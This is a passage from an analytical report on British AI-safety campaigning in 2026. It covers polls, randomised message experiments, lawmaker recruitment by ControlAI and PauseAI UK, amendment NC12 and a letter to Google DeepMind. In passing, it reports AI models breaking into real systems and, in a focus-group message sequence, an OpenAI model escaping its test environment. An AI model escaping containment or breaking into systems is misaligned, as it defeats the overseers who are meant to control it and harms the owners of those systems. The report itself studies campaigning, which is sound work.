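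Polls from later in the autumn show that people remained uneasy, but not whether September's alarm lasted. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported on 2 October that three in five Britons were not fans of the large AI companies. In late October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that worries centred on privacy and trust, and that half of Britons used AI every week. Distrust of companies and worry about privacy are different from fear of extinction. Repeating the 10 September question would test directly whether the alarm lasted. If the share of people answering "realistic" fell sharply by December, the posts would have had a brief effect on opinion, even if thousands of the people who joined PauseAI UK that week stayed.

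The surge might fade quickly, or it might persist. After the American protests that Gethin and Pons studied, tweets and searches about the protesters' issues returned to normal within about two weeks. But a protest is a single event, while Coxon's resignation led to further statements from his colleagues and his former employer's chief executive, and each gave reporters another story.

### Three explanations for the surge

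One explanation is that the event alone caused the surge. Another is that years of campaigning had prepared people to believe Coxon. A third is that the campaigns contributed mainly by turning attention into membership. More than one may be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The event alone | Worry and action rise about equally wherever people saw the news, whether or not anyone had campaigned there | Daily polls and letters to lawmakers, by region |
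| Campaigns prepared people | The rise is larger among people who had already met the campaigns' arguments | A survey that recorded earlier exposure before September |
| Campaigns recruited people | Worry rises everywhere, but action rises most where a group is easy to find and join | Sign-ups by country, search term and link |

The timing strongly supports the view that the event was necessary for the surge. PauseAI UK had been making the same argument for three years, and nothing in its earlier growth suggested that tens of thousands of people were about to join in a few days. Miller told Foot, "Suddenly the message clicks".

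But a resignation with a warning had not always drawn this much attention, and Leike's got only a small fraction of it. By September 2026, models had become far more capable and had broken into real systems, Coxon's colleagues backed him, and the public was already worried about jobs. Campaigning had also increased, but because these other conditions had changed too, the contrast with Leike can't show that the campaigns made the difference.

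#### Had campaigns prepared the public?

PauseAI UK's model of public opinion shows how preparation could matter. Earlier in 2026 the group described a bell curve of how much evidence each person needs before becoming concerned about superhuman AI. Suppose the curve is a normal distribution and a dramatic story adds evidence worth a fifth of a standard deviation. If 2.3% of people are already concerned, the story raises the share to 3.6%. If 31% are already concerned, it raises the share to 38%, a gain over five times as large, because far more people were close to their threshold.

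A campaign that had spent years moving people closer to that point could therefore deserve some credit for a surge it did not trigger. But news, personal experience of AI and statements by company leaders would move people in the same way. In the King's College London research, nearly six in ten people agreed with Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI could eliminate half of junior office jobs within five years. Amodei, who heads an AI company, may have done more than any campaigner to prepare the public on that subject.

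An earlier episode has the same ambiguity. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) found a 10-point rise in the share of Britons who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share was 5% in 2016. The rise followed both ChatGPT's release and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so its cause is unclear. The poll does show that many Britons had heard the idea of extinction from AI, and that some had accepted it, three years before Coxon's posts.

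Miller's remark that the message had clicked could mean that people had heard PauseAI's argument before and believed it only when an insider repeated it, or that they first heard it that week. A survey could have distinguished between these explanations by asking people in August whether they had heard of any group calling for a pause, then asking the same people in late September how worried they were. Asking both questions only in late September would have worked less well, because newly worried people might wrongly remember having heard the argument earlier.

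#### Did the groups turn attention into membership?

The case for recruitment is stronger, at least for sign-ups. PauseAI UK had said earlier in the year that AI progress would drive its growth more than its own persuasion would. It counted on its name and high search ranking to bring in people who became alarmed. It also planned to announce a protest immediately after any serious AI accident and have volunteers spread the sign-up page. The Downing Street protest, a week after Coxon's posts, followed that plan closely.

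September did not fit the group's forecast perfectly. The break-ins resulted from AI progress, but the surge came after a researcher made an argument, which is a form of persuasion even though it didn't come from PauseAI UK. The forecast was right if it meant that growth would come from outside events, but only partly right if it meant that growth would come from more capable models regardless of what anyone said about them.

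PauseAI UK's effect depends on what the newcomers would have done without it. Suppose 30,000 people signed up, and 12,000 of them would otherwise have joined ControlAI or another campaign. PauseAI UK would then have added 18,000 people to the movement. If those 18,000 never opened an email, the addition would have had no practical value. If 1,000 of them wrote to their MP for the first time, PauseAI UK could claim an effect on letters, although Coxon's posts caused the worry behind them.

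On the evidence so far, the resignation best explains the timing of the surge, and the groups' readiness plausibly explains why some alarmed people signed up. Earlier campaigns may also have prepared the public. That explanation is reasonable but has the least direct support of the three, and it is the hardest to test because nobody can now measure what people had heard by August.

### The disputed role of a public relations firm

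All three explanations assume that Coxon's posts were news from outside the campaigns, which a Pirate Wires report challenged on 24 September. Citing unnamed sources, the outlet reported that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking his interviews. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reposted the outlet's announcement on a conservative forum. One source, who Pirate Wires said had direct knowledge, added that the firm had arranged interviews in advance for Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to coincide with Coxon's going public.

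Coxon had denied working with any third-party organisation. In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, a piece for the conservative site RedState, Smith (2026) treated the new report as refuting that denial. However, the claim rests on unnamed sources, and the denial could have been true at the time if Coxon made it before any help was offered. Axios published its interview about a day after the posts. That speed is consistent with advance planning, but reporters would have tried to reach the author of such widely seen posts anyway.

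The answer would change how much of September counts as news rather than campaigning. If Coxon acted alone and journalists approached him, the posts and the interviews were both outside events. If the firm began helping only after the posts had spread, the first 100 million views were still an outside event, but some of the interviews resulted from campaigning. For example, if he gave 40 interviews and would have given 30 without help, the firm would have added ten.

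Advance coordination would matter most. If advocates knew when Coxon would speak and arranged their own interviews around that date, 8 September was partly a campaign launch, and comparing polls or sign-ups before and after it would measure the effects of the news and the campaign together. Even then, Coxon could have reached his views and decided to resign on his own. PauseAI UK and ControlAI also wouldn't automatically deserve credit for the firm's work, since the firm could represent safety advocates without acting for either group. Dated booking requests would show when any help began and whether the interviewers or the firm made the first approach.

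## What randomised experiments show

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened in September 2026 without Jacob Coxon's warning, but they can show a warning to a randomly chosen group of people and not to others. Several teams have tested messages about AI this way since early 2024. The messages usually changed opinions a little, but there is much less evidence that they led anyone to act.

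### Why random assignment cancels out the news

Suppose 2,000 people take an online survey on the day an AI system breaks into a bank. A computer picks 1,000 of them at random to read a warning about extinction before they answer. Of those who read it, 48% support a pause, compared with 43% of the others. The break-in may have worried everyone, but both groups had the same chance to hear about it, so comparing them removes its effect. The warning raised support by about 5 points, with a margin of error of about 4.

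The same warning might not shift opinion by 5 points outside the survey. Researchers usually pay participants to read a text that many would scroll past at home, and AI companies don't get to reply. Participants also read alone, while in ordinary life a friend's agreement or mockery might strengthen or weaken the message's effect. Most experiments measure opinions within minutes, before people have time to forget what they read.

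### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

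The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also found a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but this was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect.

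Reading the existential headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. People in every group of that experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

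This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss other problems, so ControlAI's warnings don't necessarily undermine Pull the Plug's. But critics also worry about limited resources, and an experiment on individual readers can't settle that part of the dispute. A newspaper with room for one AI story, or a minister with time for one AI bill, may have to choose between extinction and bias even if readers can worry about both.

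### Wanting action and taking it

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested messages about jobs on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician who predicted that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or no statement.

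Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The balanced statement included the benefits of AI and had more than half the effect of the pessimistic one, which gives a rough idea of how a message might fare against counter-arguments.

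The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The balanced statement increased demand for intervention but lowered willingness to sign by 3.5 points. A campaign that measured only opinion would have missed this drop and counted the balanced statement as a success.

In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, about 43% of all participants said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, but only about 3% did. The link appeared only at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they measured each statement's effect on intentions but not on signing.

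A follow-up survey of 2,991 of the participants about two months later found no remaining effect on policy views. This is the best direct evidence that the effects of AI messages fade, but it doesn't establish that they disappear completely. With roughly 750 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 5 points, so the follow-up would probably have missed an effect half the size of the original 6.7 points. Donald Trump was elected between the surveys. His election affected all four groups, so it can't by itself explain why the follow-up found no differences, though it may have helped people forget what they had read.

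### Which harms move people to act?

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, compared several AI harms in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder new to AI safety, relays the results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

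The order is bad news for groups that lead with extinction, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each harm relative to the most effective one. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act, or even that extinction moved a seventh as many people as the environment did. The post also gives only one signing rate for the whole trial, so it doesn't show whether people who read about the environment signed more often than those who read about extinction.

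The groups may have been too small to detect such a difference. Social Change Lab planned eight versions of the survey in each country, according to its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the British trial also used eight, each group had about 430 people, and signing rates near 25% would have to differ by almost 6 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

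Fear and willingness to act may also have different causes. Transformer reported that, in research by the same organisation, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. People can be frightened of a weapon without seeing anything useful to do about it, but they can take their objections to a planned data centre to a planning committee.

Extinction also came last overall in American evidence, but from a weaker kind of test. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 people which messages would make them most likely to act. Each respondent picked the most and least compelling of four messages, drawn from a set of 18, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs came first, followed by those about children. Among people aged 18 to 24, extinction came fourth of six themes.

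This method ranks messages against one another. Without a group that saw no message, it can't show whether the extinction messages would have led to more action than no message at all. It also relies on people knowing what would move them to act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to those jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

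A field trial with Extinction Rebellion shows that stated preferences can be misleading. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* quotes Shreedhar, one of the researchers, as saying that people asked for "gentle and polite" climate messages. The team then showed randomly selected adverts to more than 350,000 Facebook users around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford, inviting them to register interest in a local talk. Adverts that told people what to do and showed floods close to home did better than polite requests. An equivalent trial for AI would show people adverts about jobs, children or extinction and count how many registered for a meeting.

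### Speakers, stories and dates

There is little evidence on who should deliver a warning. In a 2023 wording test, YouGov mentioned technology leaders to some respondents and found a difference of only three points. A more direct test would give everyone the same sentence and randomly vary the speaker's name.

The order of points in a message may matter too. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious asked focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women to react to messages about AI risk by turning a dial. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and data centres, moving on to an OpenAI model's escape from its test environment, and ending with future catastrophe. Both sexes and both political camps responded well to that sequence. A campaign could use it to mention extinction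 without opening with it, but showing that the order matters would require a randomised trial comparing this sequence with others.

Warnings about AI seem to work better when they describe a particular victim. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Stories about an identifiable person raised concern more than stories built on statistics. This favours campaigns about chatbots and children over warnings that everyone will die, which have no single victim to describe.

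Telling people that advanced AI will arrive soon may achieve little. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave some of their 2,440 American participants forecasts that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060. ScienceBlog reported that support for policies such as retraining and a universal basic income barely changed. Forecasts of an earlier arrival might still affect support for a pause, which is a response to the technology itself rather than to unemployment.

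### Before-and-after surveys

Campaigners often survey an audience before and after an event, which produces much larger estimates of the effect. At a Harvard talk on existential risk, the audience's median estimate of the danger from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests. Those who answered the second survey had also just heard a speaker whose view they knew, and some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

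Asking people only once, after the message, gives even weaker evidence. In the pilot in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they had become more concerned. That figure relies on people remembering how worried they were before and being willing to say that the material had not made them more concerned.

Before-and-after surveys about protests also pick up the effects of other news. If concern about the climate rises after a week of roadblocks by Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, a heatwave in the same week may have caused the rise.

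### Disruptive protest

An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads about a protest. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a randomised trial of this kind in Britain:

- Readers of an article were more likely to name the environment among the country's top problems. The reported increase is 13%, from a baseline of 13%.
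- Average support for three environmental policies rose by 3%, from 47%.
- The share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5%, from 54%.
- Concern about climate change and intentions to act did not measurably change.

The size of the first result depends on whether "13%" is a relative increase, which would take the share from 13% to under 15%, or an increase in percentage points, which would double it to 26%. Either way, the protests drew attention to the environment and may have put some people off the label "environmentalist" without turning them against the policies.

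Backlash may also be temporary. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal-rights protests could worsen attitudes in the short term, including people's willingness to help. The organisation warns against assuming that this effect lasts, because its later research suggested that the initial backlash fades. If both good and bad effects fade, a survey taken the day after a protest will overstate the lasting effects in either direction.

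Disruptive groups can also change how people see moderate ones, which researchers call a radical flank effect. A blockade may make a peaceful group look reasonable by comparison, or it may discredit everyone associated with the cause. This matters for PauseAI, which keeps to legal protest, and Stop AI, which split from it over civil disobedience. Researchers could test the effect by describing PauseAI to all participants and a Stop AI blockade to a random half. If 44% of those who read about the blockade supported PauseAI, compared with 40% of the others, reading about it would have raised support by 4 points. A drop in support is more likely here than for most pairs of groups, because the names are similar and some readers would blame PauseAI for the blockade.

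The climate results apply only partly to AI. Most Britons have heard arguments about the climate for decades, so an article about a climate protest mainly reminds them of a familiar issue. An article about an AI protest would also have to explain the danger to many readers, so it has more potential to persuade or confuse them. The Extinction Rebellion adverts could show local flooding, but a group worried about superintelligence has no comparable photograph. The findings on attention and backlash are therefore useful as ideas to test in AI campaigns, but not as estimates of what AI protests will achieve.

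### How many minds, and could a poll detect them?

Suppose a video increases support for a pause by a net 4 in every 100 viewers. It might, for example, persuade six and put off two. If 200,000 different British adults watch it, the net gain is 200,000 × 0.04 = 8,000 supporters, or 4,000 if half of the effect fades.

Britain has about 55 million adults, so 4,000 people are about 0.007% of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change between two polls at the usual 5% significance level, each poll needs about this many respondents:

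n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the level of support and d is the change, both as fractions. With support near 50%, this simplifies to 3.92 ÷ d².

| Adults who watch | Minds changed after fading | National change | Respondents per poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 4,000 | 0.007 points | 740 million |
| 5 million | 100,000 | 0.18 points | 1.2 million |
| 55 million | 1.1 million | 2 points | 9,800 |

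To detect the change from the video's actual audience, each poll would need over 13 times as many people as there are adults in Britain. Even if every adult watched the video, two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each would probably miss the change. National polls that show no change, like a small march, are therefore not evidence that a campaign failed.

A randomised experiment needs far fewer people because everyone in one group sees the video. About 2,450 people per group would be enough to detect the immediate 4-point effect. Detecting the 2 points that last would take 9,800 per group, and the experiment would have to recruit more than that because some people won't return for the second survey. Many message tests are too small to measure lasting effects of this size.

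### How a campaign can run its own test

A group with a mailing list can run a good experiment at almost no cost by withholding an email from a random subset of subscribers. Suppose it has 40,000 subscribers and wants to know whether an appeal to write to MPs works. The group uses a spreadsheet to assign each address a random number, then emails the 20,000 with the lowest numbers. Over the next two weeks, 300 of the people emailed and 100 of the others send a letter through the group's website.

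The email's effect is 300 − 100 = 200 letter-writers, not 300. The margin of error is about 40, so the true figure is probably between 160 and 240. The group can send the appeal to everyone else after the two weeks, so withholding it causes only a short delay. That delay could matter just before a vote in Parliament, when the group might hold back 10% of the list instead of half.

A few rules keep the comparison fair:

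- Count everyone in the group chance put them in, including people who never opened the email. Those who open emails are keener than average, so comparing them with the whole of the other group would exaggerate the effect.
- Record the outcome in the same way for both groups. If letters count only when someone clicks the link in the email, the other group will score zero by design.
- Choose the outcome and the closing date in advance, and publish the result even if it disappoints.
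- Stop other appeals from reaching just one group during the test.

Testing advertisements takes more care because platforms tend to show them to the people most likely to respond. Researchers who compared people who saw an advert with people who didn't would therefore mistake existing enthusiasm for an effect of the advert. They have to randomise before the adverts are shown, either with a platform's own tool for withholding adverts or by picking regions at random.

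Many people in the advertising group never see the advert, which dilutes its measured effect. If 40% see it and sign-ups are 0.2 percentage points higher in the whole advertising group than in the control group, the effect on the people who saw it is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 percentage points. This assumes that the advert had no effect on the other 60%, which would be wrong if viewers passed it on to their friends.

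The campaign can also use the same random groups to measure how long an effect lasts. It could count how many people in each group write to an MP, attend an event or unsubscribe over the following six months. It would have to withhold that appeal from a small random group for the whole period so that it still had people to compare with.

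## Effects on lawmakers and policy

Groups rarely choose at random which lawmakers to brief, as they can when emailing subscribers, and a parliament votes on a given law only once. Evidence about lawmakers therefore comes mainly from records and witnesses. The table lists possible effects roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Effect | British example | Link to a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| A meeting | More than 160 meetings with ControlAI | ControlAI asked for them |
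| A signature | 125 lawmakers on ControlAI's statement | They signed ControlAI's text, though some may already have agreed with it |
| A speech | Westminster Hall debate, December 2025 | PauseAI UK believes three MPs used its notes |
| An amendment tabled | NC12, on emergency shutdown powers | ControlAI contributed to the drafting |
| A law passed | None for a pause or a ban | – |
| A change in company conduct | Google lets a government institute test a model before release | The access came a couple of months after a campaign letter |

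The order is approximate, because a company can reverse a voluntary change more easily than a parliament can repeal a law. Meetings and signatures are the easiest effects to attribute to a campaign, since campaigners ask for them directly. Laws and company decisions are harder to attribute because they have many more possible causes.

### ControlAI's British results

ControlAI started without parliamentary contacts in December 2024. By 5 May 2026, according to lgonza and a co-author, 125 lawmakers had signed its statement. About three staff did the work. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May, so some of the 32 may no longer have seats.

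About 48.5% of the lawmakers who met ControlAI and did not already support it went on to sign. If all 160 meetings were with such lawmakers, about 78 of the 125 signatures followed a meeting. The other 47 or so came from lawmakers who signed without a meeting or already agreed, and emails from constituents account for only a few of these. Dividing all 125 signatures by 160 meetings would give 78%, but this wrongly attributes every signature to a meeting.

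Lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably also easier to persuade than those who ignore the invitation. ControlAI says it contacted all British lawmakers, but its 93 signers make up only about 6% of the Commons and Lords combined. The 48.5% figure is a good guide to what happens after a meeting, but not to how many of the remaining lawmakers would sign.

Recruitment seems to have slowed in 2026. Andrea Miotti reported more than 110 British supporters by the end of January, or about eight a month since the start. At most 15 more signed over the next three months, or at most five a month. The most willing lawmakers may have signed early, or staff may have spent more time on the amendment.

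ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* claims that the organization "sparked" the two House of Lords debates of January 2026, while lgonza and the co-author write at one point that the debates "followed" its briefings. Dates alone are enough to check only the claim that the debates followed the briefings. To support the claim that it sparked them, ControlAI could show that the peers who requested the debates had not planned to do so before it briefed them.

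### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate among nine British campaigns. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, whose founders and members include ControlAI staff, but they published enough figures for others to test the conclusion. The rates below are calculated from those figures.

| Campaign | Who signed or joined | Per month | Per month for each parliamentary staff member |
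|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 9.8 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| ControlAI, everyone | 125 parliamentarians | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 7.25 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 MPs and peers | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 MPs and peers | 3.7 | 1.9 to 3.7 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.8 |
| Results UK (parliamentary groups) | Over 375 parliamentarians | 0.8 | About 0.1 |
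| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

The other two campaigns did not recruit parliamentarians. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months.

ControlAI gained signers faster than the People's Pledge if all 125 are counted, but more slowly if only the 93 at Westminster are. The People's Pledge counted only MPs, and ControlAI had about 46 of those, or 2.9 a month. The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, was faster than ControlAI on any count, although it had far more staff. ControlAI's rates assume a 16-month campaign, but early December 2024 to 5 May 2026 is nearer 17 months, which would lower them to 7.4 a month for all signers and 5.5 for those at Westminster.

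ControlAI has more signers per staff member than Zero Hour, but Zero Hour's range is at least as good if only Westminster signers are counted. That comparison is a little unfair to ControlAI, whose three staff also recruited the 32 devolved lawmakers. It also favours Zero Hour because more than 75,000 registered supporters helped the group put pressure on MPs.

One published comparison appears to contain an error. lgonza and the co-author write that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, while the Palestine campaign reached 6.8% of councillors. But 125 signers are 8.9% of about 1,400 people, which is roughly the membership of the Commons and Lords without the devolved legislatures. Counting only the 93 Westminster signers gives 6.6%, about the same as the Palestine campaign.

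#### What the campaigns asked for

lgonza and the co-author rate ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment. Its statement does call superintelligence a threat to national and global security, which could embarrass an MP who later changed their mind. But the only policy it asks for is that the country deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A Labour MP could sign that without opposing the Labour government. The rating for the People's Pledge is only "moderate", yet 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions to vote for an EU referendum in October 2011.

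It is harder to judge whether the issue's novelty helped or hindered ControlAI. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI, whereas the climate campaigns could rely on years of public debate. But a new issue has advantages, because parties have not yet taken sides and an MP can sign a statement without siding with one of them. Britain had also hosted the Bletchley Park summit a year before ControlAI's first approaches, so ministers had already treated advanced AI as a safety problem.

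The two authors chose the eight campaigns for variety and describe them all as well known and relatively successful. This makes the comparison harder for ControlAI than one that included little-known campaigns that failed. However, the campaigns lasted between two months and 40 years, and a long campaign's average rate falls once it has recruited the most willing people. A fairer test would compare the first 16 months of every campaign that sought named support from MPs in a fixed period. Someone without ties to any of the campaigns would draw up the list before seeing the results.

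Recruiting lawmakers quickly doesn't guarantee a change in policy. The government included a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the Big Ask's launch, and Parliament passed it in 2008. A parliamentary coalition can also shrink quickly. The Conservative Environment Network's support fell from over 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election.

### What happened to amendment NC12

The Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, tabled new clause 12 (NC12) to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in March 2026. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. The text, Sobel's (2026) *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would have let ministers create a power to shut down data centres or AI systems. They could have used that power only if three conditions held:

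- Someone or something had compromised a relevant computer network or disrupted its operation.
- An AI system had caused or contributed to the problem.
- The problem posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life.

lgonza and the co-author call NC12 the first proposed British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. The word appears only near the end, in a list of possible causes of emergencies that ministers would have to cover in a report every six months. Passing the clause would not have restricted the development of superintelligence.

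MPs debated the clause on 16 June 2026 (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Sobel said he would not push NC12 to a vote, but asked the minister to consider adding it to the bill. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already let the government direct regulated organisations, for example to stop using an AI model and isolate it, when a threat to their systems endangered national security. He did not adopt the clause but agreed to meet Sobel and another supporter, the Labour MP Melanie Ward.

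A vote on NC12 would probably have failed. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments that MPs voted on that day, and the government defeated them by 255 votes to 77, 258 to 151 and 246 to 162. The Commons then passed the bill without a vote. Sobel avoided a public defeat and gained a meeting by not forcing a vote on NC12. NC12 is good evidence that ControlAI can get a proposal debated, but it did not change the bill the Commons passed.

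Even the clause's supporters pointed to causes other than campaigning. Sobel and Ward cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models, and Ward also mentioned export controls that the Trump administration had imposed on Anthropic the week before. ControlAI may have persuaded them that superintelligence was dangerous, while new models gave them examples to use in Parliament.

### The letter to Google DeepMind

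The clearest case in which PauseAI UK may have influenced a company began in August 2025, when the group published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its AI safety commitments. Sixty-three British politicians signed it. An article in TIME established that Google had not let the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, examine its model Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. According to PauseAI UK, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter.

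The sequence fits the idea that the letter worked, but other explanations fit it too:

- The TIME article embarrassed Google. PauseAI UK could claim some of this effect, since its letter was the story.
- The institute had been negotiating for access anyway.
- Google wanted outside testing for Gemini 3 Pro because it was more capable.
- European Union duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, made Google more careful about testing.

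Process tracing is a method for choosing between such explanations within a single case. A researcher works out what each one implies about who knew what and when, then looks for documents and witnesses that could contradict it. An email from July 2025 showing that Google had already agreed to provide Gemini 3 Pro would rule out the August letter as the cause of that agreement. A message in which a Google executive proposes early access because of the politicians' complaint would be hard to explain unless the letter mattered.

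A calculation shows why the second kind is worth looking for. Suppose a researcher starts with a 30% belief that the letter influenced Google. Early access would be 95% likely if it had, and 60% likely if it hadn't. Learning about the access raises the belief to:

0.30 × 0.95 ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) ≈ 40%

Now suppose a search has a 40% chance of finding a message that credits the letter if the letter had influence, and a 4% chance if it didn't, perhaps because an employee misjudged the reason. Starting again from 30%, finding such a message would raise the belief to 81%. Finding nothing would lower it only to 21%, because companies don't write everything down and rarely release what they do write.

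The institute belongs to a government department, so a researcher could request its correspondence with Google under freedom of information law, although officials may withhold commercially sensitive material. Former staff of either organisation might be willing to talk. It would also help to know whether Google had given the institute early access to models that preceded Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it usually had, early access to Gemini 3 Pro may have been a return to normal practice, and the letter might have sped up that return or prevented another omission.

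The timing makes some influence plausible, but no one can tell how much there was without such records. The letter had a more direct effect on Parliament, because several MPs who signed it later spoke in the December 2025 debate that PauseAI UK proposed and helped to organise.

### Questions about PauseAI UK's own account

PauseAI UK had sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches for that debate. It wrote that this work had put it "in a strong position" to work with the MPs on amendments. When a commenter asked for evidence, Joseph Miller replied that he believed three MPs had used the group's notes: Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam. Mohamed then tabled one of the group's proposed amendments and asked for its advice on questions to ministers. Lake did not table the amendment but kept in contact.

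The exchange made a vague claim specific enough for others to check. Anyone with the notes could compare them with the speeches in Hansard, and an MP who repeated an unusual phrase or example from the notes very probably used them. The comparison would not show what the MP would have argued without the notes.

The commenter also asked how many MPs attended PauseAI UK's film screening in Parliament. Miller answered that two MPs, one peer and four or five parliamentary staff had come. The group's original account had not given the number, so readers could easily have imagined a larger audience.

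A third set of questions concerned PauseAI UK's scenario of a million-person march after an AI accident. The commenter gave a 50% chance that protests would keep doubling, a 10% chance that a large enough accident would happen and a 10% chance that the government would respond, for a combined chance of 0.5%. Miller put the chance of the accident at 30% and objected that an accident would itself make a government response more likely. If the chance of a response after an accident were 50%, the combined chance would be 7.5%. Neither combined figure measures PauseAI UK's effect, because some of those marches and responses would happen without the group.

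Lake and Mohamed also co-sponsored NC12, to which ControlAI contributed. If both groups counted the two MPs as evidence of their influence, they would be counting the same people twice. Knowing when each group first contacted the MPs, and what the MPs had argued about AI before then, would help to divide the credit.

### The British government's shift in autumn 2026

On 8 September, Sobel proposed the much stronger Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit the development and use of superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. ControlAI published the letter. The government opposed the bill, and backbench bills of this kind seldom become law without its support.

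Sobel introduced the bill before Jacob Coxon posted his warning that evening in California, so Coxon's posts can't have prompted it. They could have helped with the letter, which is dated 11 September. More than 70 signatures for a ban are more impressive than 93 for an existing promise to regulate. However, 70 out of 93 is not a conversion rate, because the two lists may contain different people.

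Later that autumn, Lake took up the issue in the Commons. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, announced a debate for 26 October, but on 18 November Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, still described one as upcoming and called it the first of its kind. MPs had already debated AI safety in Westminster Hall the previous December. Anyone counting debates as an effect should list them by date and title to avoid counting a postponed debate twice.

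On 19 October the government also tabled its own amendment to the cyber security bill, though this was not a move towards a ban. The amendment was meant to help the government understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Elle Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would give ministers very broad powers to inspect AI companies and test their systems. The bill was due for a major vote on 24 November, according to Martin (2026) in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

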